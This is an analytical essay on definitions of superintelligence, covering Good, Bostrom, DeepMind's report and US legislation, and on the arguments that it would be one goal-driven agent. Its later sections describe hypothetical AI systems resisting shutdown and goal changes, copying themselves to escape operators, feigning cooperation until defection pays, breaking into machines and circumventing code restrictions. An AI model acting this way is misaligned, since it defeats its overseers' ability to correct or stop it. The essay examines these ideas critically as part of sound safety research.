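# Superintelligence as a single self-organising mind with its own goals: what the definition assumes

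## The definition and its four claims

Superintelligence is a still hypothetical system that far exceeds human performance across nearly all cognitive fields. Writers on the future of AI often also picture it as one mind that builds itself up and then pursues its own goals. *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) rejects this picture, which it describes as "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence". *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) finds a similar picture in the standard arguments about AI risk, which tend to treat an intelligent agent as a unitary optimiser whose one overriding goal determines everything else it tries to get.

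The picture joins four claims:

- Ability: the system outperforms humans in nearly every cognitive field.
- Unity: it is one mind.
- Self-organisation: it organises and improves itself.
- Agency: it has goals of its own.

Only the ability claim is part of the definition. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's early wording, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote, requires superiority to the best human brains in practically every field. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, also defines superintelligence by performance. A superintelligence must reliably beat groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010, and it must do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. It must also do this across virtually all domains, which rules out AlphaFold, whose superhuman skill is limited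 to predicting the shapes of proteins. The report is deliberately loose about what counts as a single superintelligence, which may consist of millions of running copies.

### How the claims come apart

A few simple examples show that the claims are separable. A pocket chess program is one system that makes one decision at a time, but programmers designed every part of it, it plays to win because they built it to, and it can do nothing else. A sand dune takes shape without anyone arranging the grains, but it has no mind or purpose. A computer worm comes close to having agency without the other properties. It keeps spreading after its author has lost interest, but it exists as many disconnected copies, has no general ability and cannot redesign itself. A large research organisation has ability without the rest, since it already outperforms any of its members without being one mind.

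The self-organisation claim covers both self-organisation proper and recursive self-improvement. In self-organisation, a system produces order from within, without an outside designer arranging each part. In recursive self-improvement, AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build better AI still. Either can occur without the other. Engineers who use a model to select training data for its successor get some of the improvement while still arranging the parts themselves, and a market may keep its order for decades without improving. Genewein and colleagues list recursive improvement as one of four routes to superintelligence, alongside scaling up existing methods, a change of technical paradigm, and the emergence of superintelligence from large collectives of AI systems. The routes can run in parallel, but a superintelligence need not have made itself. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in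 *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, use a still stricter notion of systems that produce and maintain themselves, and they place only living organisms in that class at present.

The four claims are logically separate, but they can still be related. If someone accepts the claim about ability and gives each of the other three a 70 per cent chance, the probability that all four are true would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent, provided the three are independent. Defenders of the unified-agent view, which holds that superintelligence will be or will act as one agent with goals of its own, would reject the independence assumption. They think that great ability tends to bring goals, and that goals tend to bring unity. Much of the disagreement is about those two links.

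### Agents, goals and instances

An agent is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by treating it as choosing actions to bring about some outcome. The literature has no settled definition, and Gardner and Baulin's review found that some broad formal definitions count thermostats and even soap bubbles as agents. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a more demanding definition, in which an artificial agent has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve its goals.

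A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. The usual example is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI whose only final goal is to make paperclips. It needs electricity and money, but only as a means of making paperclips. It would also resist any attempt to change its final goal, because a version of itself with a different goal would make fewer paperclips.

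An assigned goal is an objective that a user or developer gives a system, such as planning a poetry reading. Assigning the goal does not determine whether the system values it for its own sake or pursues it for some other reason. Similarly, a person may do a job because they love the work or because they are paid, and an observer may not be able to tell which until the pay stops.

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that an observer can describe an agent's choices as seeking the highest expected number. For an action *a*, the expected utility is the sum, over all possible outcomes *o*, of the probability of *o* given *a* times the utility of *o*:

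EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A mouse in a maze might value cheese at 1, a few crumbs at 0.5 and nothing at 0. Turning left gives an 80 per cent chance of cheese and otherwise nothing, so its expected utility is 0.8. Turning right gives a 30 per cent chance of cheese and otherwise crumbs, so its expected utility is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65. A mouse with this utility function turns left. A utility function can only describe choices that are consistent with each other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* argues that human choices are not, because people sometimes want the best for themselves and sometimes care more about others, and no single function describes both. *Post-AGI Economies* (2026) extends this doubt to superintelligence and treats a single stable utility function as an assumption that needs justification.

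An instance is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context and memory. Genewein and colleagues point out that engineers can copy a program's memory as exactly as its code. Two instances may therefore start with identical histories and then diverge as they receive different inputs.

### Three senses of "having a goal"

People who dispute whether an AI "has goals" often mean different things by the phrase. They may mean that we can predict what the system does by treating it as if it had a goal (an as-if goal), that something inside the system represents an outcome and directs its behaviour towards it (a represented goal), or that the goal belongs to the system and not merely to whoever set the task (a goal of its own).

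The classic account of as-if goals is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *True Believers* (1981), which distinguishes three ways of predicting what an object will do. One can take the physical stance and apply the laws of physics to the object's material. One can take the design stance and assume that the object will work as its makers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. Or one can take the intentional stance and treat the object as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want given its purpose, then predicting that it will act accordingly. Predicting a chess computer's move this way narrows a large number of legal moves to perhaps half a dozen worth considering.

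Dennett considers the objection that his method would count everything as having beliefs and desires. His example is the lectern in the lecture room, which behaves exactly as if it wanted to stay at the centre of the civilised world. He answers that attributing this desire to the lectern yields no prediction that his audience did not already have, whereas the intentional stance is often the only practical way to predict what people, animals and computers will do. He also insists that the stance's success is an objective fact. Martian physicists who could compute every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something real if they did not see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. For complicated systems, internal states matter too. A bare thermostat could just as well control a water tank. But if it could also detect shivering occupants, compare fuel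 prices and check the weather stripping, its internal states would suit hardly any other job, and it would be natural to take them as being about the heat of that room.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, are less confident about objectivity. They examine a formal measure on which a system is goal-directed, relative to some utility function, to the extent that its decisions can be predicted by assuming it optimises that function. A mouse that heads persistently for the cheese scores high and a wandering mouse scores low. But if the cheese is removed, every path is equally good, so wandering no longer differs from seeking. They also point out that the mouse's goal could be this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger, and that its behaviour in one maze would be the same. They conclude that such a measure only shows how well a formal model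 fits a system. Dennett could accept much of this, since he allows that two rival interpretations may fit about equally well. But the difficulty is a practical one for AI, because the goals "design good vaccines" and "score well on tests of vaccine design" may predict identical behaviour in the laboratory and very different behaviour outside it.

Looking inside the system is one way to get further. The abstract of *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* proposes intervening on a system to distinguish the appearance of goals from mechanisms that store goal information. Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) intervened in this way on language models in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*. They gave a model coding jobs with two to four listed steps and looked for a signal of the next step before the model began to write it. They found one in 122 attention heads, the components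 that carry information from one place in a text to another. When they fed that signal into a separate run of the same model, the model correctly described the coming step more than 90 per cent of the time, three tokens (pieces of text) before the code for it began. When they transplanted the signal from a Python program into a C++ program, the model performed the same operation in C++ in roughly nine cases out of ten. This is good evidence of a represented goal, at least a small and short-lived one. The evidence is limited, though, because blinding those 122 heads left the model's performance largely intact, and it dropped sharply only when the researchers blinded 250.

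The goals in this experiment were assigned, however, so a system can represent a goal that is not its own. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model keeps re-reading its goal from the instructions and comparing it with the work done so far, rather than carrying the goal forward. Halfway through a step, they changed what the heads read from the instructions, and the model switched to a different step.

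*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that today's AI agents already have goals of their own. An agent that plans a poetry reading acts on a blend of its training data, two kinds of reward in training, the provider's standing instructions, the user's request and the circumstances it meets, so its goals don't exactly match anyone else's. This shows a gap between what people ask for and what the system pursues, but the system may still be pursuing a distorted version of its assignment. The unified-agent view requires a final goal that the system would keep pursuing if the assignment changed or ended. Where that goal came from matters less, since people got many of their own goals from evolution and upbringing.

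### Three senses of "one"

"One mind" is no clearer. It may mean one ability, a single general competence behind performance in every field. Evans and colleagues reject this view of intelligence in general, which they regard as having many dimensions and no single scale. The phrase may also mean one physical system, or one decision-maker with a single set of goals behind all its actions.

The physical sense is the least useful for AI. A single conversation with a language model can move between chips on different continents, as Arbel and colleagues note, and one data centre can serve two companies that are suing each other. They ask how many agents are at work when an assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to speed up a home network, and they answer with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna always gets the blame. The law has to treat the twins as two if Betty does not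 care about Anna, because punishing Anna will then never deter Betty. It has to treat them as one if each is content whenever either of them gets what she wants, since punishing one changes nothing so long as the other succeeds. This approach doesn't count bodies, and it ties the unity claim closely to the agency claim, because nobody can count the decision-makers before knowing something about their goals.

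Other writers set the boundaries of an AI mind differently. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that the user's partner in a conversation is a "quasi-agent" attached to that thread of conversation, not the abstract model or the hardware. The forum post *models differ in identity propensities* considers six possible boundaries: the instance, the weights (the numbers that training produces and that every copy of a model shares), the collective of all instances running at once, the lineage of successive versions, the character, and the model together with its tools, memory and social setting. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) observes that simultaneous instances with the same persona can hold contradictory beliefs, so shared weights do not guarantee shared beliefs.

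### One capacity, built in four ways

Suppose a health agency can use a capacity that designs vaccines far better than all human laboratories combined. Vaccine design alone would fall short of superintelligence for the same reason AlphaFold does, so suppose the capacity also performs this well in engineering, law and nearly everything else. Its builders could have arranged it in at least four ways.

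| Arrangement | Ability | Unity | Self-organisation | Goals of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Single agent with its own aim | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | Yes |
| (b) Thousands of copies of one model | Yes | One model, perhaps many decision-makers | Not necessarily | Not necessarily |
| (c) Market of specialist services | Yes, jointly | No, by default | Yes, though it need not improve | No, by default |
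| (d) Predictor that only answers questions | Yes | One system, no decision-maker | No | No |

On the unified-agent view, the single agent has a final goal, such as the lowest possible level of infectious disease. It designs vaccines because they serve that goal, and if closing the airports would serve the goal better, it would look for a way to close them. The agent might still run for years on a fixed design made by its engineers, so having a final goal does not settle whether it is self-organising.

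Whether the copies act as a single agent depends on what they share. Genewein and colleagues imagine very large collectives of nearly uniform instances that pool their knowledge and cooperate closely, and such a collective might well act as one. But if one instance has the job of winning a contract for one manufacturer, and another has the job of winning it for a rival, two decision-makers are running on the same weights. Their goals are the ones they were assigned, unless training has left the same final goal in every copy. In that case, thousands of instances could behave much like a single agent, and an observer who saw only their separate assignments might not notice.

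The market consists of separate services that model proteins, predict side effects, plan trials and schedule factories, each bidding for work. Genewein and colleagues also consider this kind of fluid organisation among very different systems. No one designs the division of labour, and no single service needs to be superhuman outside its specialty. Each service has an assigned goal, but none needs to represent the goal of protecting the public. The table includes the qualifier "by default" because *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns that simpler systems might inadvertently form a "super-agent" with goals distinct from those of any member.

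The predictor takes questions such as how likely a given protein is to protect an adult for five years, and returns a number. People choose the questions and act on the answers. We can predict its answers just as well from the design stance as by saying that it "wants" to be right, so attributing that desire to it is hardly more useful than attributing one to the lectern.

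## How superintelligence has been defined since 1965

Since 1965 most writers have defined superintelligence by ability alone. Some have added that they expect such a system to improve itself or to act on its own initiative, and readers can easily mistake these expectations for part of the definition. Most published definitions would cover a predictor that only answers questions, provided it answered well enough in nearly every field. At least one proposed law would probably exclude it, because the sponsors took the unusual step of writing autonomy into their definition.

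### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The usual starting point is a definition by the mathematician Irving John Good, who had been chief statistician in Alan Turing's wartime code-breaking team. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine. Bostrom dates the definition to 1965 and quotes it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014; passage reproduced by Bookmate).

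Good inferred self-improvement from this definition. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The argument does not require any machine to alter itself. The explosion could still happen through recursive improvement without self-organisation, if engineers switched off each machine after it had designed its successor.

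The inference also has a gap, because Good compares the machine with individuals, but teams design modern machines. Bostrom noted in 1998 that a new computer chip took about 400 engineers. A machine might beat the best of them at every part of the work and still fall short of all 400 together. Running many copies of the machine, or one copy very fast, would make up the difference, and both are plausible for software. But then the explosion depends on the supply of computers as well as on the machine's intelligence. It also depends on whether each improvement is harder to find than the last.

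Good called the machine the last invention that people would need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The proviso shows that he did not take obedience for granted, but not that he thought the machine would have goals of its own. A machine might also fail to tell people how to control it because nobody had built it to do so. Good's definition describes a single machine, but his argument would work equally well for several.

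### Bostrom's definitions of 1998 and 2003

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, defined superintelligence as an "intellect" rather than a machine, as Good had. This intellect far outperforms even the most gifted people in nearly every area, from scientific creativity to social skills and general wisdom. Bostrom left open whether it is conscious and what it is made of, giving as examples a digital computer, a network of computers and laboratory-grown brain tissue.

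He did exclude companies and the scientific community, because they are not intellects and because they perform much worse than a single human brain in many fields. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. Better organisation might overcome this slowness, but no amount of extra skill would turn either into an intellect. The 1998 paper does not explain what makes something an intellect, though having one body cannot be a requirement, since a network of computers qualifies.

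Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave the missing reason for excluding corporations and the scientific community, which is that they are "not sufficiently integrated" to count as intellects. The early definitions therefore make a weak claim about unity, that the parts of a superintelligence must work together closely enough to form one intellect. The parts need not form one decision-maker with a single set of goals, and a well-integrated system might have no goals at all.

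In the same paper, Bostrom thought that a specialised superintelligence, able to think only about a restricted set of problems, might be feasible. A general one would be capable of taking the initiative and making its own plans, and so "may therefore be more appropriately thought of as an autonomous agent". This cautious statement about how to picture such a system comes after the definition, and it moves from what the system could do to what kind of thing it is. But a system that can make excellent plans need not make any until somebody asks, just as a consultant who could run a client's company doesn't necessarily want to.

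Bostrom expected the designers to choose the system's top goal, and he recommended some form of goodwill towards people. The goal could be almost anything, an idea he later developed into the orthogonality thesis. He also argued that a system will not rationally change its top goal, for the same reason that the paperclip maximiser would resist a new one. But he restricted this argument to systems with an explicit goal structure and a clearly identifiable top goal. Humans, with their competing drives and ideals, may not have a top goal. He saw the argument as a good reason to build superintelligence with an explicit top goal, so his 2003 account of a single overriding goal was partly a design recommendation.

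Bostrom was more confident that a superintelligence would lead to a more advanced one, both by creating better hardware and by improving its own source code. Changing its own code is a form of self-modification, which Good's argument had not needed. Bostrom made no firm prediction about the number of minds. Copying software costs almost nothing, so artificial minds could soon exist in great numbers, but concentrating computing resources in "a single super-intellect" might be more efficient.

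### Bostrom's three forms

In his 2014 book, Bostrom tentatively defined superintelligence as "any intellect" whose cognitive abilities are far beyond those of people in almost every domain (reproduced in part by Likewise). He then described three forms it could take. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the chapter on these forms, summarises them.

A speed superintelligence can do what a human mind does, but so much faster that the outside world would seem very slow to it. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot manage in practice, much as humans can do tasks that other animals cannot, even if it is no faster than people at ordinary ones. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any current cognitive system across many very general domains. It does best on problems that divide into parts,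 and adding members or organising them better can improve it.

Bostrom also distinguished what each form can do directly from what it can do indirectly. The forms suit different tasks, but each could eventually create the others, so they can all indirectly do the same things. For instance, a collective of modest AI systems might design a single very fast mind. Even if the first superintelligence were a collective, later ones could therefore take another form.

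The guide questions whether collectives belong on the list, since being a collective looks more like a way to become faster or better than a separate way of being intelligent. Someone who works at ten times the normal speed will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching in parallel will find it only a little sooner. Collectives also spend more effort on communication. The guide suggests that a comparable speed superintelligence could do anything a collective could, at least as well. It answers the objection that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches by arguing that one fast system could try different approaches in turn. If this is right, a collective has no special advantage in principle, though it might still come first if connecting many systems is easier than building a very fast one.

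### Whether the later definition fits the earlier ones

In 2014, Bostrom seems to allow for collective superintelligence, which he had excluded in 1998. Existing companies still do not qualify, because none vastly exceeds every current cognitive system across many very general domains. By the same standard, being able to do more than any individual is not enough to make present-day humanity a collective superintelligence.

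The complaint about slowness also need not apply to future collectives. The reading-group guide gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react as quickly as any individual, but the company does no new thinking at that moment and relies on procedures and incentives that may have taken months or years to set up. According to the chapter, digital components could communicate about two million times faster than neurons, so a collective of AI systems might deliberate together before the thief left. A collective this closely connected could plausibly meet the 2003 standard of integration too, and the 1998 paper had already allowed for networked computers.

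organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* includes a passage in which Bostrom wonders whether the internet could become more than the backbone of a "loosely integrated collective superintelligence" and house a "unified super-intellect". His wording suggests that a superintelligence can exist before it is unified. By the 2003 standard, though, a loosely integrated system would not be an intellect, and so could not be a superintelligence however well it performed.

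The wording works if "any intellect" includes a system made of intellects, which is probably what Bostrom intended, since he lists collectives as one of the forms. But this reading changes the meaning of the term. The 2003 and 2014 definitions classify today's companies the same way, and they can do the same for tightly connected AI collectives. They differ on a loose network of AI services with no common purpose, like the market that designs vaccines. If it performs well enough, such a market could be a superintelligence under the 2014 definition but not under the 2003 one. Citing Bostrom for the view that superintelligence is by definition one mind therefore means relying on the earlier papers.

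### Later definitions based on performance

Researchers have since tried harder to specify how well a superintelligence must perform. In *Levels of AGI* (2024), Morris and colleagues rank artificial general intelligence (AGI) on five levels: emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso and superhuman. As Genewein and colleagues describe the scheme, a competent AGI matches the median human on most cognitive tasks, while a superhuman one outperforms individual experts. Morris and colleagues treat autonomy separately from these levels, so people could use a superhuman AGI as a tool.

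In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares bring the definition closer to agency by describing intelligence as a combination of prediction and steering. Steering means finding actions that lead to a chosen outcome. They define a superintelligence as a mind much better than any human at almost every prediction or steering problem. A system that could only predict would therefore not qualify, however accurate it was. However, a system can be good at steering towards outcomes that other people choose, as a taxi driver is. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to have wants of its own, but they base this on how developers train AI, not on their definition.

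In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published a statement describing superintelligence as systems that would significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. A 2026 draft bill in the U.S. Senate for a moratorium on new AI data centres quotes the statement's call for a prohibition until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development "will be done safely and controllably". The description refers only to ability, but it is ambiguous. Outperforming all humans could mean beating each human individually, which is roughly the final level of Morris and colleagues, or beating all of them working together, which is far harder.

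Genewein and colleagues remove much of this ambiguity by comparing the system with a large group of experts. They chose a high bar partly to avoid having to distinguish precisely between individuals and collectives. The system must beat the group's best result, whether that comes from one outstanding member or from a team of the ideal size. In 2003 Bostrom had judged the scientific community too loosely integrated to be a superintelligence, whereas the DeepMind definition uses a group the size of an entire research field as the standard a superintelligence must beat.

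The definition limits the experts to the technology of 2010 because people become more capable as their tools improve. Without a fixed date, a group of experts could, in the extreme case, build a superintelligence and give it the task, so no system could ever count as superhuman. Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system superintelligent once it performed almost identically with or without the help of a large group of humans. They rejected this definition because it might set a much higher standard and could lead readers to overlook that people would still have to direct the system towards results they found useful.

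The report sets the threshold for AGI far lower, at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. Current models already exceed people in many respects, so the report predicts that the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. A system that matched experts in every field without exceeding them would fall between AGI and superintelligence.

This definition doesn't require a superintelligence to be a single mind or to have its own goals. Many instances can count as one superintelligence, so copies of one model that negotiate for rival manufacturers could together qualify even though they make decisions as opponents. The definition's idea of general ability is based loosely on the Legg–Hutter measure, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, each of which comes with its own reward.

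### Definitions in American law

Legislators have been more willing to include autonomy and self-modification in the definition. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a bill that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 29 September 2025, lists three characteristics of artificial superintelligence. Such a system can operate autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives. It can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks. It also has at least the potential to independently modify or enhance its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

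A system must have all three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them. The predictor would not qualify on its own, because it has no autonomy and cannot change itself. But if an engineer could write a short program that repeatedly asks the predictor which action would work best, carries out the answer, and can also act on the predictor's advice about rewriting its own code, a regulator might reasonably call the predictor easy to modify. The bill does not define "easily". Its ability requirement is much lower than DeepMind's, since matching humans in most domains is close to what Genewein and colleagues call AGI.

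The bill is less clear about whose objectives the system pursues. It treats superintelligence as a kind of artificial intelligence, which it defines as technology that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for "a given set of human-defined objectives". Read literally, this means that even a superintelligence works on objectives that people set. The bill covers a system's own goals in a separate definition of loss-of-control scenarios, which include an AI system pursuing goals that its designers or operators did not intend. Hawley and Blumenthal thus treat independent goals as a danger to test for, and under their definition a system could be superintelligent without having them.

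These details would affect what the government does, but not which companies have to cooperate. Any developer that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a system, superintelligent or not, would have to join an Energy Department testing programme or be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would use the tests to judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence, and would propose ways to prevent or manage this, possibly including nationalisation. The bill has made little progress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* lists its latest action as referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

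*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar in September 2026, would ban systems that meet either of two tests. The first is matching or exceeding human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, and the second is being capable enough to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity. Both tests concern what a system could do, so neither requires it to have its own goals or desire power. A system with exceptional skill at cyberattacks and persuasion might meet the second test while performing poorly at chemistry, which would make it a superintelligence in law but not by any of the research definitions. The first test may be too easy to meet, since a prosecutor could argue that the leading models already match humans across a broad range of tasks. That would matter to developers because the proposed penalties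 include up to 20 years in prison.

Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the Sanders-Casar bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Hawley and Blumenthal make potential self-modification a necessary part of superintelligence, while Sanders and Casar treat it as a warning sign that superintelligence may be near.

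On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar unveiled their bill, President Donald Trump signed the executive order *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the full text. The order requires federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other documents, except statutes and historical records. The new term covers whatever the existing federal statute defines as artificial intelligence.

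That statute sets no minimum level of ability. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains that it covers machine-based systems that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for a given set of human-defined objectives. An email program that learns to recognise spam would plausibly qualify. The order therefore omits the one claim that all the other definitions share, and the objectives it mentions are assigned by people. The order was meant to change how people see the technology. MeriTalk reports that Trump had told the United Nations a week earlier that the word "artificial" made it "sound fake".

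The order's definition may be temporary. The president's science adviser had 60 days, until 28 November, to propose legislative language for a federal definition that reflects the abilities of today's most advanced systems. In the proposal, the adviser must also assess whether to modify, expand or replace the statutory definition of artificial intelligence. No proposed text appears to be public as of 5 December 2026, but it may exist, because the order requires the adviser to submit it only to the president.

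Trump has also tried to extend the term beyond the government. The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) reports his announcement that the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule with a cost-benefit analysis, and companies could challenge it as compelled speech. If the rule adopted the order's definition, listed companies might have to describe software such as spam filters to investors as super intelligence.

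### The definitions compared

In the table, "stated" means that a claim is part of the definition, and "expected" means that the author adds it as a prediction or argument. No definition includes self-organisation in the strict sense of order that arises without an outside designer, so the self-organisation column records self-improvement and self-modification.

| Definition | Ability | Unity | Self-improvement or self-modification | Goals of its own |
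|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Stated: far beyond any individual | Not stated, though he describes one machine | Expected: it designs better machines | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Stated: far beyond the best human brains | Stated weakly: it must be an intellect | Not stated | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 2003 | Stated: far beyond the best human brains | Stated weakly: it must be sufficiently integrated | Expected: better hardware and source code | Expected, cautiously: an autonomous agent whose designers choose its top goal |
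| Bostrom, 2014 | Stated: far beyond humans | Not required: loose collectives count | Expected: each form could produce the others | Not stated |
| Morris and colleagues, 2024 | Stated: beyond individual experts | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated: autonomy is separate |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Stated: far beyond any human at prediction and steering | Not stated, though they describe a mind | Not stated | Expected |
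| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | Stated: well beyond all humans | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Stated: beyond large groups of experts | Not required: millions of instances may count as one system | One possible route | Not stated |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill, 2025 | Stated: at least human level in most domains | Not stated | Stated: potential self-modification | Autonomy stated, but not independent goals |
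| Sanders and Casar, 2026 | Stated: at least human level across a broad range, or able to disempower humanity | Not stated | A precursor | Not stated |
| The White House, 2026 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | No: objectives are human-defined |

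## The case for one mind with goals of its own

Since the research definitions leave out goals of its own, holders of the unified-agent view have to argue for them. Their case comes mainly from Bostrom, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, and Yudkowsky and Soares. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Developers train AI to succeed at hard, long tasks, and systems that succeed at them behave as if they want something.
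2. What they want could be almost anything, however intelligent they are.
3. Almost any goal gives a system reason to keep running, keep its goal and gain resources.
4. The first system with a large enough lead could stop rivals from catching up.
5. One agent then decides what happens next.

### Almost any goal at any level of intelligence

The orthogonality thesis, as Bostrom (2012) stated it in *The Superintelligent Will*, is that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, so that in principle a system at almost any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. An agent could use that skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and becoming a better planner would give it no reason to find the work pointless.

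Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent mind would not necessarily see that it ought to do something better, or act on it if it did. He draws on David Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, but his argument does not depend on Hume. Even if some moral facts motivate everyone who fully understands them, a system might plan superbly and lack the faculty needed to understand them fully. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. This preference may be irrational, but the man could still be extremely good at planning how to satisfy it.

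The defence depends on defining intelligence narrowly, as skill at planning. Bostrom's early definition of superintelligence included general wisdom, and a reader who thinks wisdom involves caring about the right things could accept the thesis for planners but doubt it for superintelligence. But planning skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do. The thesis also leaves open how hard it would be to give a system any particular goal.

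### Why a harmless goal may not stay harmless

Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some instrumental goals help with so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He lists self-preservation, goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged), cognitive enhancement, better technology and more resources.

One of his examples of a harmless-looking final goal is calculating the digits of pi. Suppose an agent wants only to calculate as many digits as possible, produces a trillion a day, and learns that its operators will switch it off tonight. If it keeps working, it gets one trillion more. If it spends the day trying to copy itself to a computer where it could run for ten years, it gives up that trillion for a chance at about 3,650 trillion. The attempt has the higher expected utility if its probability of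 success exceeds 1 in 3,650, or about 0.03 per cent. The agent would have this reason to copy itself even if it didn't fear death or value its own existence.

If the operators offered instead to rewrite the agent so that it calculated digits of *e*, it would resist for the same reason as the paperclip maximiser, since it places no value on a future without digits of pi. For software, Bostrom thinks goal-content integrity is in a sense more fundamental than survival. Losing the original may not matter much if an identical copy is running elsewhere, but an agent that survives with the wrong goal will never produce another digit of pi.

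A more modest goal may not solve the problem. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep using more resources to check their number and whether they meet the specification, because each check removes a little more doubt. This argument assumes that checking uses up nothing the agent cares about. A small penalty for using resources would eventually end the checking.

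The argument has other exceptions, most of which Bostrom points out himself. An agent might change its final goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain, or delete part of a goal that takes up too much memory. It might not want more intelligence if it can get reliable advice. Powerful rivals complicate the reasoning further, in ways Bostrom says nobody fully understands.

Incentives could also deter the pi agent from escaping. If the operators credibly promised it another 100 days of work for accepting tonight's shutdown, its escape plan would need a nearly 3 per cent chance of success to be worth trying. But the promise would work only while cooperating served the agent's goal better than escaping. Bostrom warns that such an agent could behave well for years and turn on people as soon as it expected more digits from doing so.

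### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro had already made a similar argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). He argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain tendencies, which he called "drives", unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a talk that year, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he illustrated them with a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while off. It would also break into other machines, copy itself and steal resources.

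Omohundro expected self-improvement to be especially hard to prevent, because a better algorithm helps with every later game and the robot would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers made it averse to changing its own code, it might build a second program to do the forbidden computations. Before changing itself, it would want to state its goals clearly so that later versions kept them. A robot that valued both chess and draughts would need to decide how much to value each. Omohundro thought this would push it towards an explicit utility function, because agents with inconsistent preferences can waste resources or let others exploit them.

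The robot's behaviour would depend heavily on the details of its utility function. If it wanted a high number in the register that counts its wins, it could simply change the number and stop playing. It would have a reason to keep playing only if it valued actual victories. Bostrom agreed with the general idea but disliked the word "drive", which suggests an urge. Few people would say they have a drive to fill in a tax return, though most have good reasons to do it.

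Ordinary chess programs show none of this behaviour. *Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post, points out that they ignore illegal moves by their opponents and do not look for more games to win. Omohundro's robot differs because it has a model of the world beyond the board and a goal that concerns that world. Great skill at reaching an outcome in a narrow domain is therefore not enough to produce the drives, so the phrase "of any design" is too strong.

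### The missing step

The arguments of Bostrom and Omohundro apply only to systems that already have goals. The orthogonality thesis is about which goals an intelligent agent could have, and doesn't imply that every intelligent system has a goal. The instrumental convergence argument takes a final goal as given and derives further goals from it. In his talk, Omohundro defined an intelligent system as one that is trying to accomplish some goal. None of the three arguments applies to the predictor that helps to design vaccines, because it isn't trying to maximise anything in the world. It therefore has no reason to avoid being switched off.

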